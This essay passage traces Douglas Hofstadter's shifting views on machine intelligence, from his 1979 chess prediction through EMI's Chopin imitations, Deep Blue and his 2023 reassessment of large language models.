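Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, expected the standard to change. Asked about Deep Blue in 1996, he wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested playing Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. AlphaGo met the Go standard in 2016, and in 2026 OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra drafting a tax return.

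### Hofstadter's record

Hofstadter is the clearest example of a critic who changed position, because he wrote down his expectations early and discussed them publicly for more than forty years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and music, he predicted that no chess program would be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game and say, "Let's talk about poetry." The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that expert chess needs a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

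He also didn't expect programs to compose music with new kinds of beauty for a long time, and he called it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a twenty-dollar music box might soon produce pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach. The book also quotes Tesler's theorem, so he knew about the habit of redefining intelligence long before anyone could accuse him of it.

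His view of music was the first to be challenged. In the spring of 1995 he found a mazurka that EMI had written in the style of Chopin, the composer he loved most. After he had played it several times, it seemed new and expressive, and he decided that it would be "cowardly and dishonest" to call the program trivial. He began playing genuine pieces and EMI's imitations to audiences. About a third of listeners usually failed to pick out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory staff mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's.

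In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised it did not. He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now placed it below them because it lacked emotional depth.

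This is a plain case of demoting a task after a machine's success, with dated statements from before and after. He had predicted that only a general intelligence could play chess so well. Deep Blue did so with no other abilities, so he was right to give up the prediction.

A year later, McDermott used the same comparison with flight to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that to deny Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter agreed about what the machine did, but McDermott saw thinking as a result that different mechanisms can achieve, like flying, while Hofstadter saw it as one way of achieving that result, like flapping.

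Hofstadter chose a marker that was not safe from machines. By 1996 he had spent months troubled by EMI, yet he named music as something that still separated people from computers, and said that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced it at an artistic level. In 1997, according to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, he organised public meetings on whether computers were approaching human creativity, covering chess, Go and language, among other subjects.

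In *Sounds Like Bach*, written about a quarter of a century after his book, Hofstadter wrote that if EMI could keep producing music that moved him, then Chopin, or music, or the human mind itself must be "a lot shallower" than he had thought. Most critics respond to a machine's success by lowering their opinion of the task, but Hofstadter was prepared to lower his opinion of people. Kim and McGill found a shift in the same direction in their experiments.

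Hofstadter also objected to Deep Blue for a reason that did not depend on how well it played. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says we learn nothing from its chess about how people play. He says he distanced himself from the field almost as soon as he joined it because he wanted AI to explain the mind. This is a recollection, but it is consistent with the subject of his 1979 book.

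Hofstadter kept criticizing language models until they were quite capable. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports that he energetically attacked GPT-2 and GPT-3, early models from OpenAI, and that people often cited him as an authority on their limits. According to the post, he had also been expressing worries about AI in private since at least 2014, so his later change of mind was less sudden than it looked.

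In 2023, on Amy Jo Kim's podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought computers could match human intelligence in principle, but he had expected it to take hundreds of years and had never imagined they would surpass it. Now he thought they might do so in five years, or in twenty.

His view changed partly because of an argument in his own book, that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. The random sentences he programmed a computer to write in the 1960s failed that test because the program picked words without regard to what they stood for. ChatGPT's words mostly passed, though it still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. He reasoned that if its words had meaning, there were ideas behind them, and therefore thinking,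 and therefore some degree of consciousness.

Hofstadter had stated a criterion before the machine existed, applied it, and accepted a result he hated. The last steps of his argument are open to question, because a program's words could correspond to the world without any experience behind them. He himself called the argument a "slippery slope". He links intelligence to awareness, as Krašovec's theory says people do, but he resolved the conflict by granting the machine some of both.

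His opinion of Deep Blue also changed again. In 1996 he had said that its win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. In 2023 he listed it among the "unreachable goals" whose achievement had led to the present. The general program he had imagined in 1979 had also arrived by then, but with its strengths and weaknesses reversed. Language models would talk about poetry for as long as anyone liked, but even the winner of a 2025 chess tournament between them played like a weak amateur.

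In June 2025 Hofstadter was still afraid. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked him about an explosion of machine intelligence, he said that around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity should regard its mechanical successors as "us". A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and he was now wondering whether to change it to 2033.
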